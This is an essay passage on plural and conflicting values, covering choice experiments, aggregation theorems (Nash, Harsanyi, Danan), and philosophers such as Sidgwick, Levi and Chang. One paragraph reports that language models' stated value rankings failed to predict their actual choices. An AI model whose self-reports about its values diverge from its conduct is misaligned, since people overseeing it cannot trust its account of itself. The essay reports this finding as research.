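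Herweg and colleagues let all 237 participants in their main comparison revisit their decisions, whether or not they had endorsed a rule or broken it. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. A quarter of the cases fell clearly into one of these groups, and about 70 percent of those were intentional. Mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common for the rule in the example, but intentional violations were more common for transitivity and the other two rules.

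The experiments conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a revision only to people who had asked for the rule, so someone who had never accepted it could not count as breaking it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues did count such people, and did not test the condition on removals. Together, the results suggest that people who accept a simple rule usually regard breaking it as a mistake, but that many stop accepting a rule when they can see what they would give up by following it. The results still differ on transitivity, perhaps because Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries in which regret could make preferences circular.

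Revised choices can be misleading evidence when a person has plural values. Suppose the woman who prefers job P to Q, Q to R, and R to P accepts transitivity, sees the circle and changes one of her choices. Experimenters would count this as correcting a mistake. But she could have broken the circle by reversing any of the three choices, and the top job depends on which one she reverses. It is P if she reverses R over P, Q if she reverses P over Q, and R if she reverses Q over R. Her revision shows that she wants a ranking, but not that she had one all along. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the inconsistent choices had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched them all to what the rule would pick. That person may have used the rule to settle what their preferences had left open.

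A second round would help show whether the woman has a hidden ranking. If she does, she should correct the same choice whichever pair she sees last; otherwise, the order of the pairs may well decide which job wins. The experiments also involved only the participants' own money. Nobody had to weigh their interests against a stranger's, so the results don't show how people would revise circular preferences that come from a clash between kindness and thrift.

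### Taking self-interest out of the choice

Another approach is to check whether an odd choice disappears when the person has nothing to gain from it. The convenient errors that Exley and Kessler studied did disappear. This approach makes the normative assumption that the disinterested answer is correct, which is safe for arithmetic because coins meant for a charity add up to the same sum whoever receives them.

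The assumption is much less safe for the weight she gives to other people. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), people played many small dictator games with two options each. The payoffs for both players varied at random between 1 and 5, which allows 625 different games. Most people put some positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but they weighted their own about nine times as heavily. Suppose the woman does the same and adds up the weighted payoffs. Offered 1 dollar for herself or 5 for a stranger, she takes the dollar, because it has a weighted value of 9 and the stranger's 5 dollars have a weighted value of 5. Offered 1 dollar for one stranger or 5 for another, she chooses the 5. She chose the smaller sum only when it was for herself, but one stable utility function produced both choices.

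Removing her stake can remove other motives along with self-interest. Stanley and colleagues point out that any choice about two people's payoffs involves what each of them gets, the gap between them and the size of the stakes. In an ordinary dictator game with a fixed sum, a small gift from the richer player both helps the recipient and narrows the gap, so nobody can tell which the giver cares about. When the woman chooses between two strangers, she can't be ahead of either of them. If she dislikes being ahead, that motive no longer applies, and her choices may change for reasons unrelated to an excuse.

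The test therefore misjudges anyone who endorses some partiality. A father may treat other people's children fairly and still spend more on his own. Because his partiality disappears when his child isn't involved, the test counts it as a bias, even though he endorses it.

An experimenter can keep the person's stake the same and change only the difficulty of the sum. Suppose the woman gives up 1.20 dollars when the charity will get "1.40 dollars", but keeps the 1.20 when it will get "35 + 35 + 35 + 35 cents". Her own interest and her partiality are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how she handled the numbers, at least if she doesn't care how the experimenter writes them. Even this version can detect only errors that a simpler description removes. It can't explain why a donor who understands all the figures offers 25 dollars for any number of birds.

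### Noise in the process of choosing

Some reversals may come from the way people reach a decision. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, had people in a brain scanner repeatedly choose whether to accept a proposed pair of payments, one for themselves and one for a stranger, or take a default of 50 dollars each. In their model, a person weights each payoff and adds the results, but at any moment she gets only a noisy reading of the total. She accumulates these readings until the evidence for one option reaches a threshold, then chooses it.

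Suppose the woman can give up 10 dollars so that a stranger gets 20, and that she weights her own dollars at 0.7 and the stranger's at 0.3. Giving is worth −7 + 6 = −1 compared with keeping the money, so by her own weights she should keep it. In the simplest version of such a model, the probability that she gives is

1 / (1 + e^(−c × v)),

where v is the value of giving compared with keeping, and c is larger when the threshold is higher or the readings are less noisy. If c is 1, she gives 27 percent of the time, and each of those gifts is a mistake. The mistakes are concentrated in close calls. If the stranger would get only 10 dollars, v is −4 and she gives 2 percent of the time. If he would get 40, v is 5 and she almost always gives, as her weights recommend.

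Random errors can produce a systematic skew. Say she faces 100 choices, and giving is worth −1 in 90 of them and +1 in the other 10. By her own weights, she should give 10 times. She will actually give about 32 times. About 24 of those gifts will be errors, and she will wrongly keep the money about three times. Because keeping the money is usually right for her, she has more chances to err by giving, even without any pull towards generosity.

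Hutcherson and colleagues' model reproduced the main patterns in how often people gave, how long they took and how strongly three brain regions responded. It also explains why generous choices can be slower than selfish ones and go with more activity in two of those regions. In the model, a person who favours herself gives mostly when the options are close, and close choices take longer. The researchers could therefore explain these patterns without assuming, as some psychologists would, that a second system has to work to overcome a selfish impulse or that giving brings a special reward (a "warm glow").

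That is good evidence that noise and a weighted sum could produce such data. It is weaker evidence that any particular gift was a mistake, because that label comes from weights fitted to the same kind of choices. The label also depends on the normative assumption that the steady weights are the person's values and the fluctuations around them are not. Suppose instead that the weight the woman puts on strangers varies from day to day, and that at this price she gives whenever it is above 0.35. If it is above 0.35 on 27 percent of days, she gives as often as before, but every gift expresses what she values that day.

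Hurrying her could separate these explanations. Lowering the threshold c makes a noisy decision noisier, so if time pressure halves c, she should give 38 percent of the time instead of 27 percent. If the weight she applies varies from day to day and she applies it without difficulty, hurrying her should make little difference.

The model is most likely to be wrong about someone who is torn between two strong values and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. She will also waver and take a long time to decide. Fitting the model to her choices means giving her an average weight and treating the less frequent choice as an error. More time to decide is a better test than less. If her wavering is noise, an evening's thought should move her towards one answer. With c at 3, for example, the noisy woman gives only 5 percent of the time. If she is torn, she may be no closer to an answer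 the next morning.

### Asking for each value separately

All the methods described so far infer values from choices between particular options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this can fail even when a person answers every question honestly and without random error. They study people who must say how an automated system should decide questions such as who receives a kidney. Researchers usually ask such people to choose between two outcomes in one case at a time, then look for a rule that fits the answers.

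In one model, a person judges whole rules by several priorities, each of which has authority for her. Some priorities, such as "save the most people", can be applied to one case at a time, while others, such as equality, also depend on what happens in the other cases.

One of their examples has two recipients and two identical goods. In a similar case, the woman must write a rule for allocating two equal grants, one in spring and one in autumn. Each can go to her cousin or to a stranger in equal need. She gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. A rule scores 1 for equality if each person gets one grant and 0 otherwise. Its score for family is the share of grants that goes to the cousin.

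| Spring grant | Autumn grant | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin | Cousin | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Cousin | Stranger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Stranger | Cousin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Stranger | Stranger | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

An interviewer now asks the woman who should get the spring grant, without saying who will get the autumn one. Equality favours whichever of the cousin and the stranger won't get the autumn grant, by the same amount in either case. If she gives the two possibilities equal weight, equality cancels out and only family is left, so she answers "my cousin". She gives the same answer about the autumn grant. Her answers make her seem to care only about her family, although she cares mostly about equality. The interviewer combines them into a rule that gives both grants to the cousin. That rule scores 0.10, although two others would have scored 0.95.

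She can also appear inconsistent. If she imagines on Monday that the cousin will get the other grant, and on Tuesday that the stranger will, she will give opposite answers to the same question. An observer could easily mistake this for a bias or a change of heart, although her priorities have stayed the same.

Asking more single-case questions doesn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in every such question, any weight from zero to just below one fits the answers equally well, however many there are. Showing the woman all four rules would solve the problem here, but realistic cases have far too many rules to list. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities first and then using those priorities to interpret their answers, but they have not tested this on people.

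Their model also distinguishes conflict from indifference, which can look the same in forced choices, by recording the reasons for each option separately instead of only the difference between them. Suppose the reasons for two options total 0.45 and 0.40 in one choice, and 0.06 and 0.01 in another. The difference is 0.05 both times, so an ordinary weighted sum treats the two choices alike. But the first resembles choosing between one's mother and 1,000 strangers, and the second resembles choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Flanigan and Si classify a choice as a conflict when the reasons are strong overall and the difference between the two sides is proportionally small.

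People do seem to feel such conflicts. In an earlier interview study about kidneys, one participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent, and one who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of that study's 20 transcripts, but they counted hedging and self-correction as signs, and people hedge for many reasons. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

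Asking about values one at a time is also the most direct way to look for a changed preference. If the woman puts equality first in spring and family first in autumn, something has changed. If she says both times that each matters a lot and that she can't rank them, she has plural values. Going back to the old context, the test described earlier, could show whether a change in her conduct lasts, but not which value had changed.

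The normative assumption is that the priorities people state are their own. This can be wrong about the donor who first says he values variety after hearing the argument against splitting his gift, or about a woman who names equality because it sounds better than family. An interviewer could reduce the first problem by recording people's priorities before showing them which of their choices need defending.

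Tests of language models show how much their stated priorities can differ from the ones they act on. In 2025, researchers asked models to rank values and compared each ranking with the one implied by the model's choices when those values conflicted. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.115 for GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025). The stated rankings were therefore useless for predicting these models' choices. The correlations don't establish that the stated rankings were the reverse of the enacted ones, because two unrelated rankings of 20 values would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.318 about one time in six. They also don't show which ranking, if either, should count as the model's values. Newer models may behave differently.

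### Is there a coherent agent behind the errors?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the idea that a true preference lies behind a biased choice. They argue that economists who try to remove biases from people's choices treat a person as a rational agent, with coherent preferences that don't depend on context, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. But psychologists have found no such agent, and economists have not explained what mental process would produce its preferences.

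Their example is a cafeteria customer whose choice between cake and fruit depends on how the food is displayed. They imagine someone with the same tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He may still want the cake more when it is at the front, and he has made no mistake that better reasoning could correct. Similarly, the woman might reason perfectly and still want to give when the collector is in front of her but not when she reads his letter.

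Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct for people's errors without believing in an inner agent. They can ask what someone would choose if she had no false beliefs and had paid attention, and treat the answer as a guide to what would benefit her. This is a fair defence of the method when that question has a definite answer. But it doesn't show that removing errors always leaves one definite preference, which Infante and colleagues dispute.

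A better reply is that calling a choice biased requires a standard the choice fails, and an agent can have such a standard without ranking everything. When the woman traded her way from 5 dollars each to 4 dollars each, the result was worse by both of her concerns, even though her ranking had gaps. If she adds up the charity's coins wrongly, she has made a mistake, whatever she values. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, the standard was a rule the participants had asked for.

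The objection has more force against estimates of how generous someone really is. DellaVigna and colleagues concluded that most donors at the door gave more than they would have liked, and Hutcherson and colleagues concluded that some gifts were mistakes. Both conclusions require that, without pressure or noise, the donor would trade her money for other people's at a definite rate. If the woman has no such rate, "she gave 10 dollars too much" is neither true nor false. The experiments on revision suggest that whether someone has a definite preference depends on the person and the rule, so researchers have to establish that one exists before they estimate it.

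Granting each method its normative assumption, the three readings lead to different expectations.

| Evidence | Bias | Changed preference | Plural values |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees that her choices break a rule she accepts | She corrects the same choice each time | She says each choice was right when she made it | She defends the violation, or corrects different choices on different occasions |
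| Her own interest is no longer at stake | A self-serving error disappears, and other errors remain | Her new concern for others still shows | The clash between herself and others disappears, and clashes among her other values remain |
| She decides under time pressure, then with time to think | Noisy errors increase under pressure and fade with thought | Her choices differ between dates more than between fast and slow decisions | She still wavers after long thought when strong reasons conflict |
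| She states each value separately, on two dates | Her values stay the same and condemn the choice | Her values differ between the dates | Her values stay the same, and she can't say how much of one is worth how much of another |

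## Settling the conflict or leaving it open

Suppose the evidence shows that the woman has plural values, one selfish and one altruistic. She still has to do something with her money, say 100 dollars. Each dollar she keeps is worth 1 by her selfish value, and each dollar she gives is worth k by her altruistic value, where k is larger when a dollar does more good. The last dollar kept or given counts for as much as the first.

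### Adding or bargaining

She could settle the conflict by adding the two values with equal weight. If she gives g dollars, the total is

(100 − g) + k × g.

She gives everything away when k is above 1, because every dollar she gives raises the total, and she gives nothing when k is below 1.

Or she could treat her two values as two people who have to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail, and the rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If both fallbacks are zero, the product is

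(100 − g) × k × g.

Here k multiplies the product by the same factor whatever she gives, so the best gift is 50 dollars whatever the value of k.

| k | Gift under the equal-weight sum | Gift under Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 |

She gives 50 dollars at every value of k, so anyone watching would call her insensitive to scope. Nash intended the rule to work this way. He assumed that nobody can measure one person's utility against another's, so he required the division to stay the same when one party's utility is multiplied by a constant. A hundredfold rise in the good a dollar does is such a multiplication, so it leaves her donation unchanged. The rule therefore suits an agent with no exchange rate between her values, who can't use the sum until she has put both on one scale.

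A donor who bargains like this ignores k only when she decides how much to give. She still considers k when she chooses a charity, because once she has allotted 50 dollars to her altruistic value, she serves that value best by sending all of it to the charity with the highest k.

The rule's weakness is that the gift it recommends depends largely on the choice of fallback, which is what she would do if her values failed to agree. If she would keep all 100 dollars, no gift could satisfy her selfish value better, so she gives nothing. If she would spend 40 dollars on herself and waste the rest, the rule recommends a gift of 30. When two people negotiate, either can leave, and what happens then is a matter of fact. It is much less clear what it means for a negotiation between one person's values to break down.

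### Harsanyi's argument for weights

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, wrote about societies, but his theorem applies to one person's values as Arrow's does. It has three premises. Each value ranks gambles by their expected utility. The agent as a whole does so too. And if every value is indifferent between two gambles, so is the agent, a condition called Pareto indifference. It follows, as Mongin (1994) states the result, that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the values' utilities plus a constant. (Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied sound ones.)

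The 100-dollar example shows why the premises are so restrictive. If k is 2 and the woman tosses a coin to decide whether to keep everything or give everything, her selfish value gets 50 on average and her altruistic value gets 100. An even split gives them the same amounts for certain. Both values are therefore indifferent between the split and the toss, so by Pareto indifference she is too. But an agent who follows expected utility values a coin toss at the average of its two prizes, which can't be higher than the value of the better prize. So she can't think the split is better than both keeping everything and giving everything unless she rejects a premise.

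She could reject expected utility for herself as a whole. She would then like the toss as much as the split, and prefer both to either prize. The economist Peter Diamond defended a preference of this kind in a 1967 criticism of Harsanyi, arguing that a toss gives each party a fair chance. But if she wins the toss and keeps everything, she holds a prize that she ranks below a toss, so she has reason to toss again. To stop, she has to count the first toss as having given her altruistic value its chance, which makes her preferences depend on history.

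Rejecting Pareto indifference lets her prefer the certain split to the toss even though the two are equally good by each of her values. She then seems to care about balance for its own sake. But if balance is one of her values, it belongs on the list with the other two, and Harsanyi's argument applies to all three. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on what a powerful AI should maximise, recommends dropping the intuition about equality instead, on the grounds that the axioms are much more basic. That seems too quick, because even if each axiom looks basic on its own, an unwelcome consequence of several together is a normal reason to doubt one of them.

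She might also deny that her values are linear. If both have diminishing returns, a weighted sum can favour a split. The division that maximises Nash's product also maximises ln(100 − g) + ln(k × g), so the way she divides guaranteed amounts of money can't show whether she is bargaining or adding two logarithms. Her choices between gambles could distinguish the two. If only her own money were at stake and she were indifferent between a certain 50 dollars and an even chance of 100, diminishing returns couldn't explain why she splits.

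Harsanyi's premises also require everyone to use the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails when the parties use their own subjective probabilities. Within one person this should rarely matter, unless she believes in the charity when she feels generous and doubts it when she feels poor. Allowing small exceptions to the Pareto condition would still leave her with something close to a weighted sum, as *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves.

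### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi proved that weights exist, but he didn't prove that they are equal. The woman could measure her altruistic value in units half as large, which would double k without changing anything she cares about. "Equal weight" therefore means nothing until she has fixed the units. Philosophers raise a related worry about the theorem itself, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports it under Broome's name, "the standard objection". The utilities represent preferences between gambles, and unless they are connected to well-being, it isn't obvious why their total should matter morally.

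An agent who satisfies the premises must use the same weights in every situation, whichever weights she picks. She can't, for example, give strangers a weight of 0.3 at the door and 0.1 on the pavement.

Perhaps she can only narrow the weights down. In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) studies groups whose members have gaps in their own rankings, and lists multiple selves among the things that can cause such gaps. He proves that, unless a rule treats all options as equal, it can't meet all four of these requirements: work for every set of such members, rank any two options only by how the members rate those two, satisfy Pareto indifference, and produce a complete ranking that follows expected utility. He offers two partial replacements that use a range of weights. One ranks an option above another only when every weighting in the range does. The other scores each option by its lowest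 weighted total across the range, which always gives an answer but violates a condition of expected utility.

Danan suggests that a society might use the first and fall back on the second. Suppose the woman's altruistic weight is between 0.2 and 0.6 and her selfish weight is the remainder.

| k | What every weighting favours | Gift with the highest minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | keeping everything | 0 |
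| 2 | no agreement | 33 |
| 3 | no agreement | 25 |
| 5 | giving everything | 100 |

The unanimous answers are sensible, since she gives when a dollar does a great deal of good and keeps her money when it does little. The fallback is odd because she gives less at k = 3 than at k = 2. The minimum is highest when both values score the same, and when each dollar is more effective, a smaller gift brings the altruistic value up to that level. An observer would find this harder to excuse than giving a flat 50 dollars.

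### Fixed budgets and trades

Many donors never look for weights. They set a budget, such as a tenth of their income, and stop thinking about it. This can waste money when the good a dollar does changes over time. Suppose the woman gives 10 dollars a year, and a dollar does 1 unit of good this year and 4 next year. Her gifts do 10 + 40 = 50 units of good. If she gave all 20 dollars next year, they would do 80.

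Nash bargaining has the same flaw if she bargains separately each year. With 100 dollars to divide in each of the two years, she gives 50 each time. Over both years, this does 250 units of good and leaves her 100 dollars. If she bargained once over both years, she would keep all the money this year and give it all next year, which would do 400 units of good and leave her the same 100 dollars. She does better by trading across the two years, much as John and David did better with their pizza contract.

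The trade depends, though, on her promise to give 20 dollars next year in return for keeping an extra 10 now. By then she has spent the extra money, and nothing forces her to give. If she gives only her usual 10 dollars, she achieves 40 units, which is less than if she had never made the trade. If that is the worst she would do, the trade does more good on average only when the chance that she keeps her promise is above one in four. If she might give nothing at all, the chance has to be above five in eight.

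In the opposite case, a dollar does 4 units of good this year and 1 next year, so she should give 20 dollars now and nothing later. This time the risk is to her selfish value. Next December another collector may ask her to help with another emergency, and if she gives him 10 dollars, she will have spent 30 instead of 20. A fixed budget keeps her from giving extra every time a year seems exceptional, which may be why people stick to one even when they know it is inefficient.

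A promise can also fail without any weakness of will. If she cares less about the charity next year, she will no longer want to pay. She also has a motive to misjudge the terms, because it is comforting to think "My money will do four times as much good later" when she would like to spend it now. Exley and Kessler's participants made convenient errors of this kind.

Saving solves part of the problem. She can put 10 dollars this year into an account that can only pay charities, then send both gifts next year. This still costs her 10 dollars each year, achieves 80 units, and doesn't depend on her keeping a promise to herself. Bringing next year's gift forward is harder, because she has to take a loan that only her own restraint will make her repay. Ainslie's repeated game gives her some reason for restraint, since she can make such trades in future only if she has honoured the earlier ones.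 If she has often broken them, giving the same 10 dollars every year may be the best arrangement she can enforce, even if it makes her look careless about k.

### Sidgwick's two principles

All these methods assume that the conflict ought to be settled. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick came to doubt that reason could settle it. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he found two principles that each seemed self-evident on reflection: that a person should pursue her own greatest happiness, and that she should pursue the greatest happiness of all. He found no deeper principle to decide between them. They would agree if a just God rewarded self-sacrifice, but he didn't think philosophy could establish that. He called the result the dualism of practical reason.

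On this view, the woman can reasonably keep her 100 dollars or give them away, whether k is 2 or 2 million. Derek Parfit objected that this can't be right at the extremes, because nobody has good enough reason to let a million people die to spare herself a minute's discomfort. He thought we can compare the two kinds of reason, but only very roughly, so a person may often do either when the stakes are similar but not when they are wildly unequal. Sidgwick's view also leaves no room for compromise. When k is above 1, an even split maximizes neither her own happiness nor the general happiness, though many people would choose it.

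Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer made a different argument against the dualism in 2012. They argued that natural selection would have made people believe in self-interest whether or not it was a true principle of reason, but that universal benevolence is much harder to explain this way. If so, only benevolence keeps its authority. A defender of Sidgwick can reply that an evolutionary origin doesn't make a belief false, and that evolution may explain some of benevolence as well. Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right about which of the woman's two values reason supports, she will still have both.

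### Levi on deciding without resolving

In *Hard Choices* (1986), Isaac Levi asks how an agent can choose well while her values still conflict. He treats every weighting of those values that she has not ruled out as a possible resolution of the conflict. An option is admissible if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one of these weightings. If several options are admissible, she may pick one by a secondary test, such as avoiding the worst outcome, without pretending that the test expresses her values.

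Suppose the woman allows every weighting of her own payoff against a stranger's. She can choose (10, 0) or (4, 4), where the first number is her payoff and the second is the stranger's. The first option is best if she gives her own payoff more than 0.4 of the weight, and the second is best if she gives it less, so both are admissible. Her secondary test is to protect whoever does worse, so she takes (4, 4). Now suppose (0, 10) is added. Under any weighting, at least one of the two extremes scores 5 or more, while (4, 4) scores 4, so (4, 4) is no longer admissible. She has to choose an extreme, and may take the (10, 0) she just turned down.

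This is a menu effect, and Levi would not call it a mistake. The compromise was defensible while it was best under some resolution of her conflict, and with the new option available, it is no longer best under any. Critics may object that someone who endorses no weighting has little reason to demand that her choice be the best under one of them, and that (4, 4) is the only one of the three options that gives everyone something. Levi's rule is more convincing if she expects to settle the conflict one day, because she then knows that she will wish she had chosen something other than (4, 4), however she settles it.

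If she protects the worse-off party every time her other values conflict, an observer could also reasonably describe this secondary test as a third value that she ranks below the first two.

### Chang on options that are on a par

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but they aren't equally creative, because a slightly more creative Michelangelo still wouldn't be more creative than Mozart. On Chang's view, the woman's two options could likewise be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

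Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are still comparable, although neither is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative. She imagines a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi, who is plainly less creative than Mozart and who improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one small improvement could make him incomparable with Mozart, so she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

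The woman can apply the same argument to k. At k = 1,000, she is sure that giving is better. As k falls by one percent at a time, she reaches a range where she can no longer say so, but she never seems to reach a point where her money and the stranger's need can't be compared. Parity therefore fits her case better than Sidgwick's dualism, because she can settle the conflict when k is large enough.

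Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Small steps do add up, so an argument that relies on their smallness is suspect. John Broome had proposed in 1997 that in such cases it is vague which option is better, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Chang replies that the two feel different in practice. We can stipulate whether a borderline man is bald and lose nothing, but if the woman can't choose between the bank and the relief agency, stipulating that the bank is better leaves her feeling that something is unresolved. That is a fair description of hard choices, but the feeling may come from how much is at stake, which is usually very little in a borderline case of baldness.

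In later work, Chang adds that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason she didn't have before. The woman who joins the relief agency through such a commitment hasn't discovered that it was better. If she turns down the bank's improved offer a year later, an observer may think that she has become stubborn or that her preferences have changed. The second explanation would be close to the truth.

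### Soares on false consistency

Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that an agent gains by closing the gaps in its preferences, but he warns people against closing them by force. His essay *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, on the blog Minding Our Way, describes an error he calls false consistency, in which someone silences all but one of her conflicting desires to look coherent. In one example, Carol says that a homeless person who steals 10,000 dollars should serve five years. When Soares asks about a banker who steals 10 million, she wants to say ten years, but she remembers her first answer and says life.

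Carol's second answer fits her first, but she can't tell from consistency alone which of the two to change. She might have done better to reduce the five years. Soares recommends that people in her position imagine a negotiation between the parts of themselves, assume that each part has some good reason for its view, and ask what would satisfy it. They can leave the inconsistency alone until they have done that.

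He calls inconsistency a bug. He says that someone who faces a decision about large numbers should multiply and act on the answer, even if part of her finds that cold, and make peace with that part afterwards. So his advice is compatible with his argument to Wentworth: both favour a more coherent agent, and the essay is about how fast to become one.

Anyone who would rather not pay can abuse this advice. The woman can negotiate with herself for years while she keeps the money, and the people the charity would have helped have no say. If she counts the conflict as settled only when every part of her is comfortable, the most stubborn part can also prevent a settlement. And some reluctance deserves no respect. A man who feels an unease he can't explain about hiring foreigners should probably not assume that it comes from good intentions.

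### Judging what is good for a divided agent

The woman's sister takes no part in her inner debates, but may still have to decide what would be good for her. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a cautious test that counts x as better for someone than y only if she never chooses y when x is available. They use the choices directly, whereas Green and Hojman judge a change by the preferences that might lie behind the choices.

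Suppose that the woman picks job P over Q, Q over R, R over P, and P when all three are on offer. She never takes Q when she could have P, or R when she could have Q, so the criterion ranks P above Q and Q above R. But she has chosen both P and R when the other was available, so those two stay unranked. The criterion can leave pairs unranked, but it can never produce a cycle. If it ranked P above Q, Q above R and R above P, she could not choose any job when all three were on offer, because each would be ruled out by another.

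What counts as the same option in two settings matters here too. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. But the woman avoids the discomfort of refusing a collector if her sister answers the door, so the sister should treat the collector's presence as a condition of the choice and compare giving 20 dollars with keeping it. The woman has chosen each of these when the other was available, so the criterion ranks neither above the other.

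*Which choices merit deference* (Ferreira 2022) gives the example of Norah, who chooses an apple over a Snickers bar a week ahead but chooses the Snickers bar when the time comes. Again the criterion ranks neither option above the other. Ferreira also reports Rubinstein and Salant's complaint that the criterion ranks fewer options as observations accumulate. Suppose someone means to give every time but absent-mindedly keeps the money on one occasion in a hundred. After ten choices, there is a 90 percent chance that an observer has seen no slip and ranks giving above keeping. After 500 choices, that chance is below 1 percent, so the criterion almost certainly leaves the two options unranked.

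The criterion can still be useful despite its gaps. The buyer in the chocolate auction bid between 30 and 50 euros for a milk bar, depending on the number she had heard. If those are her extremes, she is better off buying at any price below 30 and worse off at any price above 50, whichever account of her bids is true. Her friend gets no guidance only when the price is between 30 and 50. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such ranges shrink towards the ordinary economic measure as a person's choices become more consistent.

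They also prove that the criterion sometimes requires unanimity. If each setting brings out one consistent ranking, and the woman could face any menu in any setting, then x is better than y exactly when all her rankings put x above y. The sister is then in the same position as the committee with vetoes. She can't say whether a standing order would be good for the woman, but she can accept an employer's offer to refund half of any gift if the woman would accept it in every mood. In *Fairness for multi-self agents*, Bade and Segal-Halevi (2023) apply a similar test to sharing goods among several divided people. They find that in some larger groups, every efficient division leaves at least one self of one person envying somebody else's share.

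### Choices that are mistakes

A gap does no harm, but critics also have a more serious objection, that the criterion can rank two options in the wrong order because it counts mistakes as choices. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, describe someone who looks only at the first page of search results and takes the best item there, y, although she would have preferred x on a later page. If x is always on a later page, she never chooses it when y is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's test ranks y as better for her. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, cites this result to support modelling how people pay attention before judging what is good for them.

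Bernheim and Rangel foresaw the problem and allow an analyst to discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step off the kerb and get hit by traffic from the right. Stepping out does not show that these visitors want to be hit. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from a brain scan or from a simple test of what the person knew. Discarding choices made under a misunderstanding leaves fewer that conflict, so the criterion ranks more options. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made under such a misunderstanding and that the person's other choices contradict.

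This works for the search engine, and perhaps for the donor who adds up a charity's coins wrongly. It works much less well for the woman, who knew what she was doing both at the door and on the pavement. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, go further and treat the varying choices as distortions of one underlying preference that an analyst can try to recover. But an agent with plural values may have no single underlying preference, in which case Bernheim and Rangel are right to draw no conclusion about the woman.

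The sister might ask the woman in advance which of her choices should count. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that this helps. Her answer would be another choice made away from the collector, so it can't show whether such choices deserve more respect than those she makes face to face.

Ferreira still defends a version of the idea. He would count only the choices that a person says, at the time of the evaluation, she would want to repeat. If Norah says a week later that she would want the Snickers bar in both situations, then at that moment the Snickers bar is better for her by her own standards. He accepts that such reports are fallible and can depend on how the question is put. One merit of his proposal is that it gives some weight to the woman's remark to her friend, since saying "I wish I had given more" is close to refusing to confirm the 20 dollars. But Ferreira doesn't assume that the answers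 stay the same over time. If the woman confirms the gift in March and the detour in June, her sister will know whom to side with on each date, but will still have to decide whether to set up a standing order that covers both.
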